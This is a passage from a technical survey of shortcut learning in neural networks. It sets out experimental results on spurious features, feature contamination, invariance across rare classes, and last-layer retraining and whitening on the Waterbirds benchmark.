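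The experiments give limited support. On photographs with coloured borders that matched the label 95 per cent of the time, the predicted relation between decay strength and delay didn't hold. In a small convolutional network, accuracy without the borders was 58 to 69 per cent under weak decay and 55 to 58 per cent under intermediate decay, which was predicted to do better. Intermediate decay did work best in ResNet-18, but the reported comparison used only one random seed. Shrinking weights also don't show that a network has changed features. In two versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in how they normalised activations, the squared weights fell by about the same proportion, but accuracy without the borders was 78.1 per cent in one and 50.5 per cent in the other.

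In the other paper, Li and colleagues attribute the switch to the noise in small batches. They model training as a game in which each example is a player that chooses to train either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network, and its payoff is how much its own loss falls as a result. Training can settle with all examples choosing core or all choosing shortcut. Core can have the higher payoff when every example chooses it, but shortcut has the higher average payoff when the other examples are evenly split. They prove that in this game full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and small random batches favour the core feature.

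This result is about the game, and it applies to a real network only if their assumptions hold there. They assume that the two parts of the network already exist early in training, don't overlap, and gain or lose examples according to a fixed rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show separate groups of units, but these form during training and only when exceptions are common enough. Their theorem also shows the shortcut winning under stochastic gradient descent, though with batches so large that there is little noise. On coloured digits, Li and colleagues observed that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour and random noise in the images increased it.

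Neither weight decay nor small batches can be a general remedy, since Shah and colleagues varied both and the networks still didn't rely on the slabs. The compression account has the best experimental support of the three. In both this account and the XOR analysis, reliable cues last longer because fewer examples contradict them. But the compression account doesn't describe how gradient descent moves from the cue to the complex rule.

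### Changing the class without changing the response

A network that ignores a useful feature also makes a kind of error that ordinary robustness tests miss. These tests usually make a small change that preserves the true class and check whether the network's answer changes. To detect the missed errors, a test can change the true class and check whether the answer stays the same. If the photograph defines the class in the joined images, for example, the test could replace a car with a truck while keeping the zero.

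Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the hidden activations of networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet. This is a stronger result than the network's answer staying the same, because nothing computed from those activations alone could detect the difference. They attribute the problem partly to training with cross-entropy loss.

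Training a network to be less sensitive can make this worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to keep the same answer under any change up to a certain size were more likely than ordinary networks to miss changes to the true class. Some changes within that limit alter what the image shows, so a network that keeps the same answer must get them wrong.

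### When simplicity helps

The usual reply is that simplicity bias is also a large part of why neural networks generalise. Many functions fit any finite training set, and most of the complicated ones would be useless on new examples. A network biased towards complex functions would avoid the linear cue, but it might memorise its training data.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation functions of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. This made the models' outputs less sensitive to fine detail compared with coarse patterns. After further training on CIFAR-10, a smoothed ResNet-50 averaged 92.1 per cent accuracy on the original test set and two newer ones, up from 90.7. But its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent.

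The best setting also depended on the task and the network. On wildlife camera photographs, the ResNets did best with slightly smoother activations, while a vision transformer, which already had a stronger simplicity bias, did best when the researchers weakened that bias. "Simple" here means insensitive to fine detail, not a boundary with few pieces, and the researchers didn't plant a shortcut in any of these datasets. The gains therefore don't contradict Shah and colleagues.

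Which effect prevails depends largely on whether the core feature is simpler than the unreliable alternatives. Marty and colleagues built a case in which the core feature, a digit's shape, was simpler. They flipped some labels so that shape predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time, and used two groups of images in which the colours had opposite meanings. A pattern along the edge of each image identified its group, so pattern and colour together predicted the label perfectly, but using them required memorising 100 patterns.

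The networks relied on shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data and switched to the patterns when trained on more. Shape leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about each label, so if the patterns took 3,000 more bits to describe than shape, the switch would come at about 4,900 examples. A network that used the patterns could fail on images with new patterns. Simplicity bias therefore protected the networks here, and training on more data of the same kind made them less robust.

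Pretraining can make a network more likely to rely on the core feature by making that feature easier to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of a complex feature's description, so it needs less new data to prefer that feature over a simple cue. They didn't test this, but it fits Lim and colleagues' result for dogs and cats, where pretraining reduced reliance on fur colour.

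## Irrelevant features in nonlinear networks: discarded or kept

Deep networks can retain irrelevant features in many layers, although these ought to be easier to ignore than the useful features that other networks ignored, such as slabs and photographs of trucks. The Trifeature networks only partly suppressed their irrelevant features. In the three-feature model, the weight on brightness decayed to zero, but that model has no hidden layers.

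### Synonyms and small displacements

The strongest evidence that networks discard irrelevant features comes from data in which the network must learn what to ignore before it can do the task. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) generate such data with the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model. A program starts from a label, turns it into a few high-level features, and turns each of those into a few low-level features, just as a dog has a face and a body, and a face has eyes and ears. The program can write each high-level feature in m different ways, called *synonyms*. No two high-level features share a synonym, so the low-level features always determine the label.

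The program then places each informative feature at random in a small block that otherwise contains s₀ empty positions, so features shift slightly from one input to the next. With two levels, ten classes, ten synonyms, two parts per feature and two empty positions for each part, an input has 36 positions, four of them informative. Each class can take 10³ × 3⁶ = 729,000 forms.

The choice of synonym and the exact positions are irrelevant to the label. But the network can't ignore them by setting a weight to zero, because the values that identify the synonym also identify the high-level feature. Instead, it has to respond the same way to all synonyms of one feature and differently to synonyms of another.

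To measure whether a layer does this, Tomasini and Wyart take an input x, replace its low-level features with random synonyms to get p(x), and compare the activations f_k at layer k:

S_k = (average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(p(x))‖²) / (average of ‖f_k(x₁) − f_k(x₂)‖²)

where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated test inputs. A value of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer as much as switching to a different input, and 0 means that the layer is invariant. A second measure, D_k, does the same for small displacements.

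For networks trained on larger and larger datasets, the test error stayed high and then fell quickly at a certain dataset size. S₂ and D₂, the sensitivities of the second layer, fell below a threshold at about the same size. This held for several kinds of network, including ResNets and fully connected ones.

Part of this result follows from low test error. Swapping synonyms doesn't change the label, so an accurate network must give nearly the same answers before and after the swap. The second-layer result is more informative, because the weights after that layer could have cancelled the variation instead.

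The explanation is again about correlation. Every version of a high-level feature, whatever its synonym and position, has the same correlation with the label. Gradient descent therefore gives all the versions similar weights, once there are enough examples for the correlation to stand out from sampling noise. Synonyms and displacements are both just versions of the same feature, which is why the network learns to ignore them together. For a network with separate weights at each location, the number of examples needed grows as

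P* ∝ (s₀ + 1)^L · n_c · m^L

where L is the number of levels and n_c the number of classes. The first factor arises because a given weight sees an informative feature in only one of every (s₀ + 1)^L inputs. In the example with 36 positions, the product is 9,000, up to a constant, while there are 7.29 million possible inputs.

This is less certain for photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks that are less sensitive to smooth distortions of the image have lower test error. But Tomasini and Wyart had no way to swap "synonyms" in a photograph, so they couldn't test that half of their prediction.

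### Information that rises before it falls

In the hierarchy data, the network has to merge the irrelevant variation before it can find the label. The *flanker task* from psychology poses a different problem because its irrelevant feature is of the same kind as its core feature. A person reports the direction of a central arrow and ignores the arrows around it, called flankers. People are slower and less accurate when the flankers point another way.

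In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied a game version of the task that uses birds instead of arrows. The birds can face in four directions, form seven layouts and appear anywhere on the screen. The model is a seven-layer convolutional network whose outputs set how fast evidence builds up for each direction, and it responds when the evidence for one direction reaches a threshold. They fitted a separate model to each of 75 players' choices and response times, then trained linear decoders on every layer.

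The central bird's direction could be decoded with 27 per cent accuracy in the first layer, where chance is 25, and with at least 97 per cent by the fourth. The flankers' direction and the layout also became easier to decode through the middle layers, then harder. The birds' position kept getting easier to decode until the second-to-last layer. So the network first extracted irrelevant information and then partly suppressed it, rather than filtering it out at the start.

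A likely reason is that the network uses the same direction detectors for every bird, so it can't find the central bird's direction without also finding the flankers'. In the third layer, the activation patterns that encoded the central bird's direction overlapped heavily with those that encoded the flankers' directions.

In the later layers, single units lost more information about the flankers than the whole layer did. Suppose the central bird's direction is t and the flankers' direction is f, each +1 or −1, and two units compute t + f and t − f. Either unit alone carries half a bit about f, because it equals zero half the time and then leaves f undetermined. But half the difference between the two units is exactly f. Someone who examined one unit at a time would therefore overestimate how much the network had discarded. Such mixing may be common. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and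 colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a family of tasks with several contexts, ReLU networks tend to reuse units across contexts instead of keeping separate ones for each, and that this tendency grows with the number of contexts and layers.

Jaffe and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a model suppressed the flankers and how many flanker errors it made, although they had expected less suppression to lead to more errors. Errors correlated with the angle between the directions encoding the central bird and those encoding the flankers in the layer. The closer these were to perpendicular, the less accuracy fell when the flankers conflicted with the central bird. This suggests that a network can ignore a feature by storing it where it doesn't interfere, although a correlation across 75 models doesn't prove that the angle is the cause.

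Jaffe and colleagues fitted these models to human behaviour, including mistakes. The flankers influenced the players, so they weren't strictly irrelevant to the training data. The researchers also trained the same networks on the correct directions. These networks made no extra errors when the flankers disagreed, although they were less confident, and their two sets of directions were closer to perpendicular. Decoders recovered the flankers' direction from their late convolutional layers about as well as before. But their single units carried more information about it than those of the human-fitted models, so the loss from single units was partly a result of fitting human behaviour.

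### The dispute over compression

A linear decoder finds only the information that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby instead measured all the information, in bits, that a layer's activations T reveal about the input X, which is called the *mutual information* I(X;T). *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) recounts that they found two phases in a small network with tanh units. The layers first gained information about both the input and the label, and then lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this second phase, *compression*, is why deep networks generalise. On this theory, the network discards noise and task-irrelevant detail, although the loss has no term that rewards doing so.

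Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLUs and found no compression except in the last layer, which used sigmoid units. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports their conclusion that the compression came from activation functions that level off at both ends, not from learning itself.

Researchers estimated the information by rounding each activation into bins, which helps explain this. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the range of tanh, a unit whose values spread evenly over the bins would carry up to 4.9 bits. As its weights grow, most values move into the two outermost bins, and the unit then carries about one bit at most. The estimate falls whether or not the lost detail was relevant. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its values keep spreading out.

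Without rounding, the information can be infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, which makes it of little use as a measure. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids this problem by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values, so the information is finite and can be computed exactly. Compression appeared in the output layer and in the last hidden layer of tanh networks, but not in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. Larger networks had so many possible activation patterns that they lost no information.

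These results are evidence against the claim that every network goes through a compression phase, but a network may still compress in some tasks. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found compression even with ReLUs when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information.

Total information also doesn't reliably show which features a layer has made harder to use, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. A layer could reversibly scramble a feature until no linear decoder could recover it, and I(X;T) wouldn't fall. The suppression in the Trifeature networks is therefore compatible with the absence of compression in ReLU networks.

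### How an uncorrelated feature gets in

Contrary to the linear model's result, training a nonlinear network can even add irrelevant features to its weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this *feature contamination*. They prove that it happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, even though the core features predict the label perfectly and the background features are independent of both the core features and the label.

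A network with two hidden units shows how. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let brightness b be 0 or 1 with equal probability for both kinds of bird. One hidden unit computes ReLU(uy + vb) and raises the output. Suppose u starts at 0.2 and v at 0.1. The input to the ReLU is then 0.2 or 0.3 on waterbirds, so the unit is active, and −0.2 or −0.1 on landbirds, so the unit outputs 0.

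A silent ReLU passes on no gradient, so only the waterbirds change this unit's weights. Zhang and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(1 − yf, 0), whose gradient with respect to f has the same size for every example with a margin below 1. Averaged over all the photographs, the gradient has size 0.5 for u, because half of the photographs are waterbirds, and 0.25 for v, because those waterbirds have an average brightness of 0.5. The weight on brightness therefore grows half as fast as the weight on the bird.

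With a linear unit, landbirds and waterbirds both contribute to the same weights. Their pushes on brightness, the irrelevant feature, cancel (0.25 − 0.25 = 0), while their pushes on the bird feature add up (0.5 + 0.5 = 1).

The second ReLU unit responds to landbirds and lowers the output. Its weight on the bird becomes negative, but its weight on brightness grows just like the first unit's. If the two units have weights of the same size, the network outputs u + vb for a waterbird and −(u + vb) for a landbird. Brightness still contains no information about which bird it is, but it enlarges the margin for both birds, which lowers the loss until the margin reaches 1. In the linear model, any response to brightness raised the loss.

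Problems arise when brightness shifts. Suppose training ends with u = 0.8 and v = 0.4, which gives margins of 0.8 and 1.2. If b falls to −1 in deployment, the margin drops to 0.4. When several irrelevant features shift together, a unit's input can fall below zero, in which case the unit outputs zero and stops passing on the core feature as well.

In the main theorem, the loss on data like the training data approaches zero, while the loss on shifted data stays constant up to logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't establish how many answers become wrong. In the two-unit example, the output shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so the drop in accuracy must come from something the example leaves out, such as noise or unequal units.

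The argument also depends on the irrelevant feature having a nonzero average. If brightness were −1 or +1 with equal probability, training on the waterbirds would raise its weight about as often as lower it. Centring the inputs would help in this example, but it may help less in a deep network. ReLU activations are never negative, so the features that reach later layers usually have a positive average.

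In simulations with 32 core and 32 background features, the ReLU network's loss on shifted data stayed high, while a linear network's loss was low on both shifted and unshifted data. Contamination also occurred with other activation functions, such as tanh, and with a different optimiser.

### Evidence from deep networks

Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy CLIP's internal representations of ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on each original and each copy, and tested its accuracy on ImageNet and on five related test sets with sketches, unusual viewpoints and other changes.

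| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, original / copy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted sets, original / copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4 / 69.9 | 39.4 / 31.6 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 / 79.7 | 60.6 / 48.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4 / 73.6 | 57.6 / 37.1 |

The two ResNet copies did almost as well as the originals on ImageNet but lost 8 and 12 points on the shifted sets. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, since a copy should inherit them from its original. But the copies also trained on far less varied images, and a copy that matches CLIP on ImageNet photographs may not match it on sketches. Contamination is one explanation for the gap, but the lack of variety could cause much of it in other ways.

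A more direct test added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 images. Visualisations of the trained ResNet's features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. This shows that the irrelevant colour affected the learned features, but not how much it reduced accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues' coloured line, which lowered accuracy when it became brighter, is better evidence that an uncorrelated feature can do harm.

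Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data stores irrelevant features in a form that later layers can separate linearly, rather than removing them. This would fit the linear case, where contamination doesn't occur, but their evidence is still preliminary.

Irrelevant inputs can also disturb a hidden layer without affecting the output. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) describes a network trained to output a position on a ring from inputs that also contained irrelevant noise. After the network had learned the task almost perfectly, its output stayed accurate as training continued, but its hidden units kept changing which positions they responded to, and they changed faster when the noise was stronger.

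### Common classes and rare ones

In a linear model, an irrelevant feature has one weight, and every class helps to remove it. If deep networks worked the same way, a network that had learned to ignore rotation in common classes would ignore it in rare ones too. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*

They used images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and rotated each image by a random angle. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. In two other versions, the background intensity or the thickness of the strokes varied instead. To measure invariance, they compared the classifier's probabilities P for an image x with those for a transformed copy x′:

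average of Σⱼ P(j|x) ln[P(j|x)/P(j|x′)]

The sum runs over the classes, and zero means complete invariance. With two classes, a classifier whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the image rotates would score 0.37.

The classifiers were much less invariant on images from rare classes, for all three transformations. Showing the rare images more often during the later part of training helped somewhat but didn't close the gap, since repeating five images adds no new rotations. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more transformed copies of them. The classifiers were still less invariant on the smaller classes, so invariance depended mainly on how much variation the network saw within each class.

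Zhou and colleagues leave open why the invariance doesn't transfer. One possibility they didn't test, based on the contamination argument, is that many units respond to only one class, so examples of other classes can't correct those units' weights.

As a remedy, they propose training a second network to imitate the variation found across the whole dataset, then using it to create new versions of the rare images. Combined with resampling, this raised accuracy averaged over classes from 42.2 to 50.0 per cent on the characters with varying backgrounds, and from 64.5 to 75.2 per cent on German traffic signs. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection with more than 8,000 species.

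Invariance can carry over better when someone reuses a trained network for another task. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that, in experiments on synthetic images, performance on the new task depended strongly on whether the original training had involved the same transformations as the new task. This mattered more than the number of training images, the architecture or how the old classes related to the new ones.

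### When to expect each outcome

A network's answers should become nearly invariant to an irrelevant feature if the feature varies widely within every class and the training set is large enough to make chance correlations small. This invariance is reliable only for feature values like those in training. If a class has few examples, it is safer to expect the network to remain sensitive there, even to changes it ignores in other classes.

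Whether the hidden layers also lose the feature depends more on how the network solves the task. They should lose much of it when the solution requires treating the feature's different values alike, as with synonyms, and probably when the layers are narrow. They are likely to keep it when the detectors that extract it also extract the core feature, as with the flankers, or when the layers are wide enough to store both features without interference.

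Contamination by an irrelevant feature is most likely when units respond mainly to one class and the feature has a nonzero average. The feature then affects the network's confidence during training but not its answers, so accuracy on held-out data won't reveal it. A test could reveal it by pushing the feature beyond its training range and recording the margins as well as the answers.

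## Birds and backgrounds: the Waterbirds images

Waterbirds is the real counterpart of the imaginary bird collection in the earlier examples. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2020. They cut birds out of one set of photographs, CUB, and pasted them onto scenes from another, Places, so that bird and background match in 95 per cent of the training images. Because the two parts come from separate files, a researcher can swap the background and leave the bird unchanged.

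The 4,795 training images form four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

These counts come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. (Their text attaches the counts to the opposite kinds of bird, apparently by mistake, since landbirds are the larger class.)

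After ordinary training, their ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 98.1 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 74.9 per cent. The average weights each group by its share of the training images. If the worst group is the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2 per cent of the images, getting a quarter of them wrong lowers the average by only 0.3 points.

Training settings that hardly affect average accuracy can greatly change worst-group accuracy. Across eight combinations of step size, weight decay, batch size and random cropping, average accuracy ranged from 94.4 to 98.1 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 24.1 to 76.5 per cent.

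### Changing the background

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on sets of 1,200 of these images. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy rose on congruent test images and fell on incongruent ones. An optimal classifier's accuracy changed far less.

If the bird and the background err independently, an optimal classifier should follow the bird whenever the two disagree, until the background is just as predictive. Even at a background predictivity of 0.95, the odds favour the bird by about 5 to 1. The networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would, so they had a shortcut bias.

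This calculation assumes that the classifier can identify both features without error, but the networks had to learn to recognise birds from 1,200 images. A network that often mistakes one bird for another can be more accurate if it also uses the background. The size of the bias may therefore depend on the number of images.

To test availability more directly, Hermann and colleagues altered the backgrounds and compared networks at the same background predictivity. They enlarged the birds, which left less room for the background. They also divided the image into a three-by-three grid with the bird in the centre and removed one to eight of the outer squares. In other versions, they turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. Each change made the networks more accurate on incongruent images.

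Removing squares is the cleanest of these tests because it does not change the bird. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, and a grey background may make a coloured bird stand out. But all the changes had the same effect, which is good evidence that the networks used both the area and the colour of the background.

The pattern also held when Hermann and colleagues trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. This training could change the weight given to existing features but not create new ones.

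### Birds on plain grey

A network that classifies a duck on a lawn as a landbird may never have learned to recognise ducks, or it may recognise the duck but give that evidence too little weight. To distinguish these possibilities, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of the dataset, then tested them on the usual composites and on the same birds against plain grey.

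| Training images | Worst-group accuracy on composites (%) | On grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Agree in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Agree in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without incongruent examples and did very badly on them. But it told the birds apart on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained to do that.

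The network's output for a composite helps explain this, because it was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, much like Cy + Sa in the three-feature model. For example, if a duck contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a lawn contributes −3, the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. On plain grey, only the +2 remains, so the answer is right.

The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it couldn't have learned which background goes with which bird. It still scored only 75.2 per cent on composites, about the same as the network trained with the 95 per cent shortcut. Low worst-group accuracy, usually read as a sign of a learned correlation, can therefore also come from unfamiliar scenery.

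Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the background defined the label and the bird was the shortcut. With 95 per cent agreement between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent on composites and 93.1 per cent on backgrounds without birds, so these networks can over-rely on the bird too. But networks trained on backgrounds alone still scored 91.8 per cent after birds were added, whereas those trained on birds alone lost 20 points when backgrounds were added. The background seems harder to ignore than the bird, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' results.

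### Retraining the last layer

If the network already has features for recognising the bird, it should be enough to change their weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for this *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train the network on the biased data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image into 2,048 activations.
3. Take equal numbers of held-out images from the four groups, about 500 in all.
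4. Fit a new last layer to their activations by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

Retraining the last layer on held-out images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. Some loss is expected because the average gives most weight to images on which the background helps. *Group DRO*, a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 91.4 per cent in the worst group, but it requires a group label for every training image, whereas retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the held-out images.

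The network could not have learned the bird features from the balanced images alone. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 per cent. The network also didn't need incongruent examples to learn those features in the first stage of training. A network trained without any had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9 per cent, which rose to 89.9 per cent after its last layer was refitted to balanced data.

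### What ImageNet had already taught

It is less clear that the network learned its bird features from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how they trained the frozen layers:

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds, worst group after retraining (%) | CelebA, worst group after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
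| The dataset itself only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, and a network trained on it alone came within about 4 points of the best result on Waterbirds. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 to 53.9 per cent, which is still poor. This suggests that networks that do well on Waterbirds mostly keep a core feature they had already learned from ImageNet, rather than learning it despite the shortcut.

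CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds that a network can learn a core feature during biased training. A network trained only on CelebA's celebrity photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8 per cent for hair colour, and refitting the last layer raised this to 85.0 per cent. CelebA has about 163,000 training images, many more than Waterbirds, so a network has more examples from which to learn the feature.

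In other cases a network doesn't learn the core feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch on images that join a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where networks can ignore the photograph completely. When the digit always agreed with the label, a new last layer distinguished cars from trucks about as accurately as one fitted to a network trained on digits alone, which reached 61.4 per cent. When the digit agreed with the label in 99 or 95 per cent of images, the new layer was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the photographs alone.

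Reweighting can thus recover the core feature only if the network has learned it. A few incongruent examples were enough for the network to learn it on the joined images, whereas the network used on Waterbirds had learned it mostly during pretraining.

### Why retraining works

Some later studies found that refitting the last layer could help even when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why. They first considered *neural collapse*, in which training pulls each class's activations towards their average. The majority group dominates that average, which would bias the original last layer. The activations of held-out images don't collapse in this way, so a new last layer fitted to them might approach a fairer max-margin solution.

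Their experiments didn't support this. Neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of four datasets. The new last layer approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and the size of the smallest margin was a poor predictor of accuracy across the groups.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining on held-out images that were exactly as imbalanced as the training images gave no improvement over ordinary training, but retraining on better-balanced held-out images sharply raised worst-group accuracy.

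Methods that don't use group labels can improve the balance indirectly. One method gives the two classes equal numbers of images. Randomly removing landbirds from the Waterbirds training set until they match the 1,113 waterbirds raises the share of images that show waterbirds on land from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. Another method, *automatic feature reweighting*, weights each image in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Incongruent images tend to have a low p, so the method increases their influence.

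Balance can't be the whole explanation, though. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on balanced images the network had already trained on. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 90.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent when they used held-out images instead. The difference was much larger on the CivilComments text dataset, 58.0 against 70.1 per cent. A likely reason is that networks partly memorise their training examples, so the activations for those examples are a poor guide to which features work on new ones.

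### Whitening the representation

Balancing the groups stops the background from predicting the label. Another approach leaves the data unchanged and removes the advantage a feature gets from its scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the last layer's inputs.

The activations vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ_k be the variance along direction k, and v_k the influence that the last layer gives to that direction, measured per standard deviation. The sum of squared weights, which both weight decay and the max-margin solution keep small, is then

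‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k²/λ_k

A direction with a variance of 16 needs only a sixteenth of the squared weight to have the same influence as a direction with a variance of 1. The last layer therefore favours high-variance directions, just as the three-feature model favoured the shortcut with a scale of 4. *Whitening* centres the activations, rotates them so that the directions are uncorrelated, and divides each direction by its standard deviation. Every direction then needs the same squared weight to have the same influence.

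Holstege and colleagues prove results for a synthetic model with a core feature, a shortcut and more irrelevant features than examples. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90 per cent of examples and both features have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature's contribution to the output approaches 0.97 and the shortcut's approaches 0.02, whatever the shortcut's scale. If the noise is as large as the signal, the limits are 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the preference for features with a larger scale, but the model still relies on the shortcut as much as its predictivity justifies.

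To test this on Waterbirds, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and refitted its last layer to the training images. They gave the two classes equal weight but used no group labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with unprocessed activations. It was 23.6 points higher with whitening than with *standardization*, which rescales each activation separately and leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

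Bird and background were equally imbalanced in all three conditions, so group balance isn't the only thing that matters. This doesn't contradict Hill and colleagues, whose retraining kept the activations' original scales. Balancing changes how predictive the shortcut is, while whitening changes how available it is to the last layer.

Whitening also improved balanced retraining on Waterbirds. But the smallest held-out group in Holstege and colleagues' version of the data had only 13 images, so each balanced sample contained 52, about a tenth as many as Kirichenko and colleagues used. The benefit might be smaller with more images.

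Whitening helps only if the shortcut lies along high-variance directions. It significantly improved results on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". On MultiNLI, the whitened classifier used lower-variance directions, as intended, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need it to do the task.

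### Does pooling mix bird and background?

Both remedies depend on the last layer being able to separate the bird from the background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) argues that a standard step in convolutional networks makes this difficult. The final convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel, and *global average pooling* replaces each grid with its mean. If a channel responds to a wing in one place and to waves in another, the mean combines the two, and the last layer can't reduce the weight on one without reducing it on the other.

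They measured this on images that joined a digit to a photograph, replacing one half at a time and recording how much the network's output changed. The photograph, the core feature, accounted for 69.9 per cent of the total change after ordinary training and 81.6 per cent after last-layer retraining. Before pooling, individual locations mostly responded to only one half. When they replaced pooling with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each location, and trained it on balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95.2 per cent.

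Mixed channels don't always prevent separation. In the flanker example, a weighted sum of two mixed units could recover either feature exactly. The 81.6 per cent result suggests that the last layer didn't fully separate the features in the joined images, but those images suit the argument unusually well because the two features never overlap.

On Waterbirds, pooling seems to matter much less. ResNet-18s reached 67.4 per cent accuracy on the incongruent images with ordinary training, 73.3 with last-layer retraining and 74.6 with the attention module. The attention module's gain over last-layer retraining is only 1.3 points across three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. Because these networks were trained from scratch, their remaining errors are more likely to come from bird features they never learned well.

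The additive outputs that Kirichenko and colleagues observed don't settle the question either. Averaging over locations and then taking a weighted sum adds up evidence from every location, so if some locations respond to the bird and others to the background, the outputs will be roughly additive even when every channel mixes the two.

### How far one composite dataset can go

Results on CelebA, a dataset of unaltered photographs, also support the distinction between having a feature and giving it enough weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on nine broad classes of object. With a last layer fitted to ordinary images, it was 92 per cent accurate on objects against a black background and 86 per cent on objects against randomly chosen backgrounds. Refitting that layer to images with mixed backgrounds improved both figures, with little loss of accuracy on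 the original photographs.

The size of the effects is harder to generalise. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training images, and Hill and colleagues note that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Researchers also use versions with different splits and numbers of images, so a difference of a few points between papers means little. Methods that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet also already have most of the bird features they need.

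Some errors on Waterbirds don't come from its 95 per cent correlation. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and a similar, newer model, SigLIP 2, by matching each image to written descriptions of the classes. Neither model had trained on Waterbirds for this test, but their worst-group accuracies were only about 51 per cent. The models may have become sensitive to backgrounds during earlier training, or the pasted images may have been too unlike the images they had trained on.

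Zaazou and Thomas then trained the image encoders to give each bird the same representation on any background, using the bird's average representation over many backgrounds as the target. After this encoder training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90 per cent even when the classifier's training images contained no mismatches between bird and background. But the encoder training used birds from CUB and backgrounds from Places, the same two sources as the test.

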